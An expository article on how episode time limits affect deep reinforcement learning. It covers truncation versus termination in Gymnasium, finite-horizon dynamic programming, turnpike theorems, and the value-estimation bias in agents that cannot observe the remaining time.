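# Time limits and remaining-time awareness in deep reinforcement learning

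## Episodes, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks store what the agent has learned. Training usually runs in episodes, and after each one the agent returns to a starting position and tries again. Some episodes end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over. Many others end only because the agent has reached the time limit, T, a number of steps that the designer fixed in advance. The time limit can change both what the agent is learning to maximize and whether it has the information needed to maximize it.

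### A one-legged robot

Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and it moves only in a vertical plane. It comes with Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of reinforcement learning tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot's documentation page, describes the task. At each step the agent picks an action made up of three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques on the three hinges. It then receives an observation of eleven numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities) and a reward. The reward is 1 for each step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

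An episode ends in an environmental termination if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which in effect means the robot has fallen. Otherwise, it ends after 1000 steps in a timeout, called a truncation in the library. Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so a full episode lasts eight seconds.

A policy π is a rule for acting, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The state is the complete situation of the agent and its environment. A state has the Markov property if, once the state and action are known, further history does not improve the prediction of the next state and reward. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that states have this property, and the resulting problem is called a Markov decision process.

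Hopper's eleven-number observation contains nearly all of the state that matters. How the robot moves from a given posture and set of velocities doesn't depend on how it got there, and the horizontal position, which the observation omits by default, makes no difference on flat ground. (The library clips the velocities at 10, so very fast movements lose a little information.) But the observation also omits the step count. A robot in mid-hop at step 400 produces the same observation as one in exactly the same mid-hop at step 999, though the first has 600 steps left and the second has one. When the agent's input leaves out part of the state that matters, the problem is partially observable. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the case for an agent without a clock whenever the time limit is a real part of its task.

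### The unlimited return and the return cut off at T

What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. Pardo and colleagues write the return in two versions, one without an end and one that stops at the time limit:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} R_i$$

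Here $R_i$ is the reward that arrives at step i. The next reward counts in full, and each one after it shrinks by a further factor of γ. The unlimited sum needs γ below 1 to be sure of staying finite. The cut-off sum has a fixed number of terms, so γ = 1 is allowed, although practitioners often keep it lower anyway. The difference between the two is the tail that the cutoff removes:

$$G_t = G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t} G_T$$

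Suppose Hopper has learned to balance on the spot and earns almost exactly 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its unlimited return is 100 at every step, but its cut-off return is $(1-0.99^{T-t})/0.01$, which depends heavily on how many steps remain.

| Steps left | Unlimited return | Return cut off at T |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100 | just under 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 95.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 |
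| 1 | 100 | 1 |

Early in a long episode the two values are nearly equal, so one could train for a long time without noticing which of them the code computes. Over the last hundred steps they diverge sharply. Discounting differs from a deadline because a reward's weight depends only on how many steps away it is, while a deadline gets closer as the episode proceeds. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one, whether the agent is at step 10 or step 690.

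The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value function $v_\pi$ assigns such a number to every state, and the action-value function $q_\pi(s,a)$ assigns one to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Hopper's posture is enough to determine its value under the unlimited return, but under the cut-off return the value also depends on how many steps remain, as the table shows. The value function then needs the remaining steps as a second argument, $v_\pi(s, T-t)$.

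### Learning values from experience

The agent has to estimate its value function, and there are two basic ways to do this. Monte Carlo methods add up the discounted rewards that followed each state after the episode ends, then average these returns over many visits. If Hopper passes through a certain crouch in fifty episodes, the estimate for that crouch is the mean of the fifty returns that followed it.

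Temporal-difference learning starts at once. After a single step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it forms a target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

and moves the estimate $\hat v(s)$ a small part of the way towards it. Since $\hat v(s')$ is itself only an estimate, the method improves one guess with the help of another, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping. If the episode ends at s′ because the robot has fallen, no reward can follow and the target is r alone. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn in the middle of an episode, and on tasks that have no end. The price is that an error in the value of one state leaks into the values of the states before it. Monte Carlo averages avoid the leak, but complete returns over hundreds of steps vary a great deal from one episode to the next, and it takes many of them to get a steady average.

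A timeout affects Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning differently. A Monte Carlo return contains no rewards from after step T, so its average estimates the cut-off return whether or not the designer intended this. In temporal-difference learning, the implementer must choose whether to treat the timeout as the end of the episode (target $r$) or as an ordinary step (target $r + \gamma\hat v(s')$). Pardo and colleagues call the second option partial-episode bootstrapping.

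Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the temporal-difference idea to action values. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action on current estimates. The policy follows directly from the estimates: take the action with the highest Q, with an occasional random one during training so as to keep exploring. In a small problem Q can be a table with one entry for each state and action. Larger problems need a neural network instead, and Hopper is awkward even then, because the maximum would have to run over a continuous range of torques. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, remarked that nobody had yet shown deep Q-learning to perform well on continuous control benchmarks of this sort.

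Their own algorithm, proximal policy optimization or PPO, is an actor-critic method, which means that it trains two separate things. The actor is the policy. For Hopper and six other simulated control tasks, Schulman and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, whose output is the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its torques. The critic is a learned value function V(s). PPO runs the actor for a stretch of steps and then computes an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each action, a measure of how much better things went than the critic's estimate. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, by maximizing

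$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that this removes an incentive but does not impose a hard limit, so the ratio can still move outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between V(s) and a target built from observed rewards.

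A minor form of the timeout problem occurs in PPO. The algorithm collects experience in segments with a fixed number of steps, which can end mid-episode, for example while a robot is still hopping. The version that Schulman and colleagues describe adds the critic's value for the last state to account for the reward still to come. Whether to do the same when a time limit ends the episode depends on the task.

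In PPO, only the actor chooses actions. The critic influences behaviour only during training, through the advantages. On the control tasks, Schulman and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate parameters, so deleting the critic after training would not change how the Hopper agent moves. Evidence that a PPO critic has learned something about time is therefore not enough to show that the policy uses it. In Q-learning, by contrast, the agent uses its value estimates every time it acts, and if they rank two actions wrongly, it takes the wrong one.

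### Why episodes have time limits

Designers impose time limits partly to end episodes in which the agent is stuck. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post on the design of the library, gives the example of an agent "wandering in circles forever". A Hopper that balances on the spot is a similar case. It never falls, so without a limit its episode could continue indefinitely and no new one would start.

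The other reason to use time limits is to vary the agent's experience. An agent that restarts often from different states sees more of the state space and is less likely to settle on a policy that works only in a small part of it. Pardo and colleagues built a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. They trained on episodes of 50 steps, about enough to reach one target, and judged some limit necessary because the agent gets no reward until the cube arrives. The variety a restart adds depends on the starting states, though. Hopper always restarts in nearly the same upright pose, with random shifts of at most 0.005 in each coordinate, so a reset gets the agent unstuck but shows it little that is new.

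Neither motive determines whether the limit is part of the task. In a time-limited task, only reward earned before the limit counts, so the agent should maximize the cut-off return $G_{t:T}$. In a time-unlimited task, the agent should do well indefinitely, so it should maximize $G_t$, and the limit is only a convenience for training. Hopper can be either kind of task, with the same physics, rewards and 1000-step cutoff. If the aim is to get as far as possible in eight seconds, what happens to the robot afterwards is irrelevant. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with access to the remaining time throws itself forward at the end. The same dive is a failure if the aim is a robot that can hop for hours.

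The same cutoff can be part of the task or incidental to training. In the usual set-up, the agent cannot tell from its input which of these it is or when it will come. It cannot tell from the rewards either, since they just stop at the cutoff.

Before version 0.26, Gym, the library from which Gymnasium descends, made matters worse by reporting time limits and task termination with a single flag, "done". An algorithm that read only this flag treated a robot that had hopped well for 1000 steps the same as one that had just fallen. In Gymnasium, the limit normally sits in a wrapper, a layer of code around the task that counts steps, and the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* stresses that the wrapper's signal differs from the task's own termination signal. Under the current rule, given in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a limit inherent to the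 task counts as termination, and the observation must then include the remaining time. A limit from outside the task counts as truncation. This convention is sensible, but the designer must first decide whether Hopper's time limit is inherent to the task.

### How the question arose

Optimal control had long dealt with deadlines. Its standard tool for them, finite-horizon dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and computes a separate value and best action for each number of steps remaining. The idea was also familiar in reinforcement learning. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) listed the finite horizon among the main models of optimal behaviour and noted that an agent's policy may change as its remaining lifetime shortens. However, the popular algorithms grew out of the infinite-horizon model, in which the value of a state and the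 best action there do not depend on the time step.

Two papers from 1997 objected to this. *Economical reinforcement learning for non stationary problems* (1997) observed that dynamic programming inherently proceeds step by step through time, but that the usual applications of Q-learning had omitted this aspect. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, addressed finite-horizon problems directly. Adding the time to the state always turns such a problem into an infinite-horizon one, on which a standard algorithm can then be run, but Harada argued that this wastes knowledge. A given action moves the robot from a given crouch in the same way at step 10 as at step 500, so a single experience could improve the estimates for many different remaining times at once. An algorithm that treats each pair of crouch and time as an unrelated state cannot exploit this. Soon afterwards, *A Learning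 Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* defined versions of Q-learning and of a related average-reward method for finite-horizon problems and analysed their learning rates.

Little of this seems to have reached the benchmarks of deep reinforcement learning. Pardo and colleagues presented a first version of their paper at a symposium in December 2017 and the full version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They credited Harada with first demonstrating the importance of time in time-limited problems, but wrote that the point had since been "largely overlooked", both in the literature and in the design of popular test tasks such as Hopper. They also described their paper as the first attempt to apply the idea to reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the work of the 1990s. They did add a formal account of both kinds of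 task and experiments with deep agents on standard benchmarks. For time-limited tasks, they proposed adding the time to the agent's input, which Harada had called inefficient. They preferred this remedy because it still works when the rewards or dynamics change with time, which rules out Harada's shortcut. The inefficiency may also matter less with neural networks, which can apply what they learn at one remaining time to neighbouring ones.

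Software and surveys now distinguish termination from truncation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field. That ranking seems to be more a judgement than a measurement. The survey also cites a comparison of 250,000 trained agents, which attributed most of the variation in results to other choices, such as how the code scales observations. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still has to correct value estimates in tasks where the horizon exists only because the training code truncates episodes, since those estimates leave out the reward that would have come later.

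## How a deadline changes the best policy

### Remaining time as part of the state

In a time-limited task, Hopper's posture and velocities are not the full state because they leave out the time remaining. Adding it gives the complete state (s, k), where s is the ordinary state and k = T − t is the number of steps left. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly expands the set of states to S × {1, …, H}, which pairs every state with every time step up to the limit H.

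Pardo and colleagues describe the expanded problem as a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each time step. In Hopper, every copy has the same postures, physics and rewards. Each action leads to a state in the next copy, except in the last copy, where every action leads to a terminal state. The timeout is then part of the environment's dynamics, and an agent that knows k can predict it.

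Because the agent never goes back to an earlier copy, one can solve the stack from the far end. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best expected return from state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing more to earn, so $V_0(s) = 0$. For every k from 1 upwards,

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big],$$

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. The action that achieves the maximum is the best one for state s with k steps left. The calculation gets $V_1$ from $V_0$ for every state, then $V_2$ from $V_1$, and after T rounds it has produced the best action for every pair of state and time left. This is finite-horizon dynamic programming, also known as backward induction. *CertRL* (2020), a project that uses a proof assistant to check the theory of reinforcement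 learning, includes the theorem behind it. The theorem links the best value of a process of length n + 1 to that of the same process with length n, without assuming that the best policy is stationary.

The unlimited problem has a similar equation, but with the same function V on both sides. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) contrasts this fixed-point equation with the equations of a finite-horizon problem, which are solved backwards in time. Finding a fixed point usually takes repeated approximation, while backward induction finishes after exactly T rounds.

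The recursion requires known rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent has to estimate from samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the hardest version, in which the dynamics may differ at every step. Its bound grows with the fourth power of the horizon, compared with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) for the unlimited discounted problem. The monograph attributes the extra factor to the changing dynamics, so the deadline alone doesn't explain it.

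### Why the best policy is not stationary

Without a time limit, an agent that returns to a state at step 500 faces the same future as it did there at step 10, so any action that was best at step 10 is still best. Discounted problems with finitely many states and actions therefore always have an optimal stationary policy. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, call this property time consistency and point out that cutting the problem off at a horizon can destroy it. The best policy then consists of one sub-policy for each time step.

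Chen and Allen also let the discount factor vary with time, and treat finite-horizon problems as a special case. In this framework, a deadline is a discount factor that drops to zero at step T. As the deadline approaches and k shrinks, less time remains to collect future reward. Giving up reward now to gain more later therefore becomes less worthwhile, while actions that bring reward now but reduce it later, such as Hopper's final dive, become more attractive.

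Some tasks have no such conflict. If the action with the highest immediate reward also always leads to the best next state, the same policy is optimal at every k, so the agent doesn't benefit from knowing the remaining time.

### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a task that has two states, A and B. Every episode starts in A, where the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. The agent cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

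Without discounting, a jump with k steps left earns 1 and then loses 1 on each of the k − 1 steps that follow, for a total of 2 − k. This total is highest with one step left, so the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump, for a return of 1. The recursion gives the same policy. With one step left, the agent should jump, so $V_1(A) = 1$. With two left, jumping is worth 1 + $V_1(B)$ = 0, while staying is worth $V_1(A)$ = 1, so the agent should stay. Staying is also better at every larger k.

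Moderate discounting does not change this policy. The immediate reward outweighs even an endless run of later penalties only when γ is below 1/2, and the agent should then jump at once whether or not there is a deadline.

An agent with neither a clock nor a memory cannot follow the waiting policy. It can only jump with some fixed probability p on each step it spends in A. At T = 2, the best such policy is to jump with probability 1/2. A jump on the first step nets 0 and a jump on the second earns 1. The agent stays on the first step and jumps on the second with probability p(1 − p), so this is also its expected return. It reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2, whereas always staying and always jumping both earn 0. Pardo and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that the best such policy for any T above 1 is to stay in place.

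The claim holds for T of 3 or more. Only a jump on the last step gives a positive return, which is 1. A jump two steps earlier returns −1 and is more likely, because the agent has had fewer chances to leave A. Even earlier jumps lose more. Any p above 0 therefore gives a negative expected return (−p²(2 − p) at T = 3), so staying is best. This assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.99 and T = 3, an agent could gain about 0.00005 per episode by jumping with a probability of about 0.5%, which is too little to matter.

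So from T = 3 onwards the clock is worth the whole of the available return: 1 with it, 0 without.

### The Queue of Cars

The clock has a more gradual effect in Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem. The agent drives a car stuck behind a slow queue and has to reach an exit nine slots ahead. The safe move, staying in the queue, advances the car one slot with a probability of 50%. The dangerous move, overtaking, advances it with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode and a 10% chance of doing nothing. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so without discounting, the value of a position is the probability of reaching the exit in time.

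Suppose that the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, the dangerous move succeeds with probability 0.8 and the safe one with 0.5. With two steps left, a safe move that fails leaves a second chance, which the agent should use to overtake: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. If the agent overtakes first, the total is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a crash removes the second chance. The best move has changed although the car hasn't moved. The recursion gives these chances of success for each opening move, if the agent plays optimally afterwards:

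| Steps left | One slot away: safe | One slot away: dangerous | Two slots away: safe | Two slots away: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Compared with the safe move, overtaking adds 0.3 to the chance of advancing and takes 0.4 from the chance of staying in the same slot. The safe move is therefore better exactly when the current slot will be worth more than three quarters as much as the next one after this step. With plenty of time left, the two slots are worth almost the same, so the safe move is better. As time runs out, the current slot loses its value first, and overtaking becomes better once that value drops below three quarters of the next slot's.

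Working the recursion back to the start of the queue, nine slots from the exit, shows that overtaking is best with 12 or fewer steps left and the safe move is best with 13 or more. With no time limit and no discounting, the safe move is best in every slot, because the car is then certain to reach the exit. Discounting can also give the agent a reason to hurry, but one that stays constant as time passes. With γ below 6/7 (about 0.86), the agent should overtake from every slot even with no time limit.

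Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on this task with and without the remaining time as an input, and mapped how likely each agent was to overtake from each slot. The agent that received the remaining time learned to choose based on both its position and the time left, a policy they describe as optimal. Agents that did not receive it could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot. These mixtures were suboptimal and varied with the random seed used to initialize training.

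The maps don't show how much the clock improves the agents' chances, but a small case suggests that the gain can be modest. One slot from the exit with two steps to go, an agent with a clock can succeed with probability 0.90, and an agent without one can reach 0.88 by always overtaking. With three steps to go, the figures are 0.95 and about 0.90. The agent without a clock then does best by overtaking about half the time, but any overtaking probability between 0.4 and 0.7 works almost as well. If the exact probability matters similarly little in the full nine-slot task, that might partly explain why different seeds led to different mixtures.

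### How far back the deadline reaches

The deadline changes the best action only on the final step of the Last Moment problem and on at most the last 12 steps of the Queue of Cars. Before that, the agent should act as if it had no deadline. Mathematicians call results of this kind turnpike theorems, after the fast toll roads that a driver on a long journey joins early and leaves only near the destination.

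The theorem for discounted problems appeared in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, and *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. The proof begins with value iteration, a standard method for solving the unlimited problem. Value iteration runs the same recursion as backward induction, but continues until the values stop changing. If it starts from zero, its k-th result is $V_k$, the best value with k steps left. With γ below 1, these results converge to the unlimited values V.

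Let Δ be the smallest loss from taking one wrong action in the unlimited problem and then acting optimally. With finitely many states and actions, Δ is greater than zero. Once $V_k$ is within Δ/2 of V in every state, the remaining errors are too small to make a wrong action appear better than a right one. From that k upwards, every action the recursion selects is also optimal in the unlimited problem. The turnpike integer K is the smallest number from which this holds. In an episode of length T, the agent should follow the unlimited policy for the first T − K steps, and a different action can be better only in the last K.

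During those first T − K steps, an agent with a deadline can act exactly like an agent without one. In a 1000-step Last Moment problem, an agent that jumps only at the last step behaves the same way for the first 999 steps as one that never jumps.

The proof also gives an upper bound on K. If every reward has absolute value at most R, then $V_k$ differs from V by at most $\gamma^k R/(1-\gamma)$, and K is at most the first k that brings this below Δ/2. The bound can be very loose. For the Last Moment problem with γ = 0.99, it is 71 steps, while the true K is 1. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains that this discrepancy arises because how fast the best policy settles depends on the differences in value between states, and the total values can take much longer to converge. The value of being in the trap keeps falling towards −100 for hundreds of steps,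 but this stops affecting the choice after the first step.

Lengthening the episode until the first action matches the best one without a time limit is not a safe way to find K. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, note that value iteration can reach an optimal policy, leave it, and only later settle permanently. They also prove that K is at most the number of states when the discount factor is small enough, and that this bound cannot be lowered in general.

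For discount factors nearer to 1, K can be far larger. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that K is finite for every fixed discount factor but, in all but some exceptional problems, grows without limit near certain critical values. A made-up example shows how this can happen. An agent must choose, once and for all, between a single payment of 1 and an income of 0.01 per step. Without a deadline, the income is worth 0.01/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.99. With a deadline, the income needs time to catch up:

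| Discount factor | Number of final steps on which the single payment is better |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 138 |
| 0.991 | 254 |
| 0.9901 | 462 |

As γ falls towards 0.99, the unlimited values of the two options converge, Δ approaches zero, and the deadline affects the best choice even when more steps remain. This matters when approximating an unlimited problem with a receding horizon, which means planning a fixed number of steps ahead and replanning after each action. A small error in the discount factor could make the chosen number of steps much too short.

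At exactly 0.99, the two options tie in the unlimited problem, but the single payment is strictly better at every finite horizon. Piunovskiy warns that the theorem guarantees only that the best early action is one of those that are optimal without a deadline. If several actions tie in this way, the deadline may still determine which is best, however distant it is.

Without discounting, the values may grow forever instead of converging, so the theorem needs a further condition. Piunovskiy requires that, as k grows, the amount one more step adds to $V_k$ approaches the same value in every state. The best early actions are then ones that maximize the long-run average reward per step. The condition holds if, under every fixed policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and always has some chance of staying where it is.

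If the condition fails, the end may keep affecting the best policy however far away it is. Piunovskiy's counterexample is a walk down towards zero in which the distance left plays the role of the time left. With one choice of his parameters, a steady move covers 2 units and earns a reward of 2. An erratic move covers 2 or 3 units with equal probability and earns 2.25, which is less per unit on average. The walk ends when the position drops below zero, and the last move always earns its full reward. The steady move is best from an even distance and the erratic move is best from an odd one, even a million units from the end. An odd distance contains one spare unit, which steady moves cannot turn into extra reward. If an erratic move uses up that unit, the walker loses nothing and gains the extra 0.25.

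Hopper does not meet the conditions of the discounted theorem either, because its postures and torques vary continuously. A slightly wrong torque reduces the reward only slightly, so there is no smallest loss Δ and no guarantee that the best early action ever exactly matches the best action without a time limit. Versions for continuous problems guarantee closeness rather than an exact match. In the classical result, which *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) restates for deterministic, undiscounted control, the best path over a long enough period approaches an optimal steady level, stays near it for most of the time, and departs only in the final periods. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) describes the same division in a physics problem whose dynamics and rewards never change. The best policy ignores the time during a stationary phase, then depends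 on it during a non-stationary phase near the end, when little future reward remains. Hopper's steady gait and final dive look similar, but the theorems above don't establish how many steps before the timeout its best gait should begin to change.

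## What an agent learns when it cannot see the clock

Without a clock, an agent cannot follow a policy that changes as the deadline approaches. It also learns distorted values, which can lead it to a worse policy than the best one it could follow without a clock.

### Conflicting targets

The cause is state aliasing, which means that different situations look identical to the agent. Here they differ only in the time left. A time-unaware agent has one value estimate for a given mid-hop posture in Hopper, and visits to that posture at step 400 and step 999 both update it.

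With one-step temporal-difference learning, the two visits produce different targets for the same value estimate. Suppose the reward is 1, the next posture has an estimated value of 90 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 90.1 at step 400, where the episode continues, but only 1 at step 999, where the timeout follows. Each target is appropriate for the time left, but the agent has to fit a single estimate to both. As Pardo and colleagues explain, it learns an inaccurate average.

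The average depends on how often each kind of visit occurs. Let h(s) be the share of visits to state s that fall on the last step of an episode. If the policy is stationary and the physics does not depend on the time, the estimate settles where

$$\hat v(s) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\,(1-h(s))\,\mathbb{E}[\hat v(s')].$$

This is also the equation for a task with no time limit in which every step taken from s has a probability h(s) of ending the episode. The timeout therefore looks random to the agent. A time-aware agent avoids the conflict because it has a separate estimate for each number of steps left. The target for its last-step estimate is always the reward alone, and its other estimates always bootstrap.

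### The apparent risk depends on behaviour

The apparent risk h(s) is the probability that the agent is in s on the last step, divided by the average number of visits to s per episode. It therefore depends on the policy as well as on the task. Pardo and colleagues give two extreme cases with the same time limit T. An agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode visits it T times, and the timeout follows one of those visits, so the apparent risk there is 1/T. If the agent always leaves that state immediately, no timeout occurs there and the apparent risk is zero.

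Most states lie in between. If the agent visits a state ten times per episode on average, and is there on the last step of one episode in five, the apparent risk is 0.2/10, or 1 in 50. A Hopper that has learned to hop steadily for 1000 steps repeats every posture in its gait throughout the episode, so each posture has an apparent risk of about 1 in 1000.

Early in training, an agent that falls over after fifty steps never reaches the timeout, so aliasing does not yet affect its value estimates. Aliasing begins to affect them only once the agent can stay upright until the time limit. From then on, any change in its gait can change which postures coincide with the timeout, and therefore the values the agent is trying to learn.

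Unseen time limits are especially hard for algorithms with experience replay, which store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. The stored transitions show timeouts in whichever states an earlier policy had reached when time ran out. Pardo and colleagues argue that such transitions become obsolete as the agent's behaviour changes.

### One state and one reward per step

Suppose that a task gives a reward of 1 per step for 1000 steps and that the agent always receives the same observation. As with the Hopper that balances on the spot, the true value with k steps left is $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, or k if γ = 1. The time-unaware agent has to represent all 1000 values with a single number V, which can be far from the true value.

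A Monte Carlo learner averages the returns that follow each step. Without discounting, these are 1000, 999, 998 and so on down to 1, so

$$V_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} k = 500.5.$$

With γ = 0.99, the same average is about 90.1.

A one-step bootstrapping learner receives the target 1 + γV on 999 steps and the target 1 on the last. Its estimate settles where

$$V_{\text{TD}} = 1 + \gamma\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)V_{\text{TD}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\text{TD}} = \frac{1}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

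This is 1000 for γ = 1 and about 91.0 for γ = 0.99.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True value, 1000 steps left | 1000 | 100.0 |
| True value, 500 steps left | 500 | 99.3 |
| True value, 100 steps left | 100 | 63.4 |
| True value, 1 step left | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo estimate at every step | 500.5 | 90.1 |
| One-step bootstrapping estimate at every step | 1000 | 91.0 |

Without discounting, the bootstrapping estimate is correct on the first step and 999 too high on the last. On each of the first 999 steps, the target is 1001, which is 1 above the estimate. On the last step, the target is 1, which is 999 below it. The upward and downward corrections cancel exactly, so the estimate doesn't change.

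The bootstrapping estimate is about twice the Monte Carlo estimate because a random ending leaves more time, on average, than a fixed one. The Monte Carlo learner averages the time left in episodes of fixed length, while the bootstrapping learner computes the time left in an imaginary task whose episodes end at random and last 1000 steps on average. The same difference appears when waiting for a bus. If buses come exactly every ten minutes, someone who arrives at a random moment waits five minutes on average. If they come at random, with the same average gap and regardless of when the last one came, the average wait is ten minutes.

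Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, derived the general form of this difference. When one observation stands for several hidden states, Monte Carlo learning averages the true values of those states. One-step temporal-difference learning computes the value function of what they call the effective MDP, a model that treats each observation as a complete state. Its transition probabilities are averages over the hidden states, with weights that depend on the policy. In the one-state task, the hidden states are the thousand possible remaining times, and the effective MDP is the imaginary task with random endings.

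Their weights also include the discount factor, so a visit at step t has $\gamma^t$ times the weight of a visit at the start. The calculation above weights every step equally, as training code commonly does. With discounted weights and γ = 0.99, both estimates would be almost exactly 100, since the steps near the timeout would have little weight.

Allen and colleagues use the gap between two such estimates to detect missing information. They prove that the gap is zero whenever the observations have the Markov property and almost always positive in a broad class of partially observable problems. In the one-state task, the gap is 499.5 without discounting but only about 0.9 with γ = 0.99. Errors in the learned estimates could easily exceed 0.9, so a hidden clock could be hard to detect this way at the usual discount factor.

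Many algorithms use targets between these two extremes. The λ-return is a weighted average of targets that count 1, 2, 3 or more real rewards before bootstrapping. At λ = 0 it is the one-step target and at λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo return. For the one-state task without discounting, the estimate settles at

$$V_\lambda = \frac{T}{1-\lambda^T} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

With T = 1000, this gives 981 for λ = 0.95, a common choice in PPO, and 901 for λ = 0.99. Even λ = 0.999 gives about 583, well above the Monte Carlo figure. At λ = 0.95 the target typically covers only about twenty steps before it bootstraps, so for most steps the timeout is too far away to have much direct effect on the target.

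### The value curves for InvertedPendulum

InvertedPendulum, a standard benchmark in Gym, closely resembles the one-state task. The agent moves a cart to balance a pole and gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Episodes have a time limit of 1000 steps. Once the agent can balance the pole reliably, the cart and pole look much the same at step 900 as at step 100.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on this task with and without the remaining time as an input, and plotted the critic's estimates over the episode. With the remaining time, the estimates accurately followed the expected return, which declined linearly for γ = 1 and exponentially for γ = 0.99. Without the remaining time, the critic learned a constant, and took longer to do so. The derivation predicts this flat curve for any method that stores one value per observation.

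The paper does not report the estimates as numbers, so it is less clear whether the constant had the predicted value. In the 2017 version, Pardo and colleagues plotted the estimates over a million training steps. For γ = 1, the marks on the value axis reach 1000 for the time-aware agent but only 750 for the time-unaware one, so the time-unaware estimates probably stayed below 1000. The plot does not show whether they were converging to 500 or to about 981. Bootstrapping converges slowly here. Even if each update moved V all the way to its average target, the remaining gap would shrink by only a thousandth each time. Agents also drop the pole early in training, which lowers their returns for reasons unrelated to the time limit. With γ = 0.99, the two predictions are too close for such a plot to distinguish.

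A flat critic also makes learning noisier for the actor. If the critic has settled at the Monte Carlo average of 500.5 and PPO compares complete undiscounted returns with it, the first action of the episode appears 499.5 better than expected and the last action 499.5 worse, even if the two were identical. These errors cancel over a whole episode, but they make it harder for the agent to detect the effect of its own choices. Without discounting, the true values have a standard deviation of about 289 around their mean, compared with about 20 around a mean of 90.1 for γ = 0.99. Pardo and colleagues give larger conflicts of this kind as the main reason time-unaware PPO often fell so far behind on the control benchmarks when γ was 1.

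### A constant risk in place of a deadline

In the one-state task, the bootstrapping learner's estimate would be exactly right if every step had a 1 in 1000 chance of being the last. The expected number of steps left would then be 1000 at the start and still 1000 after 990 steps.

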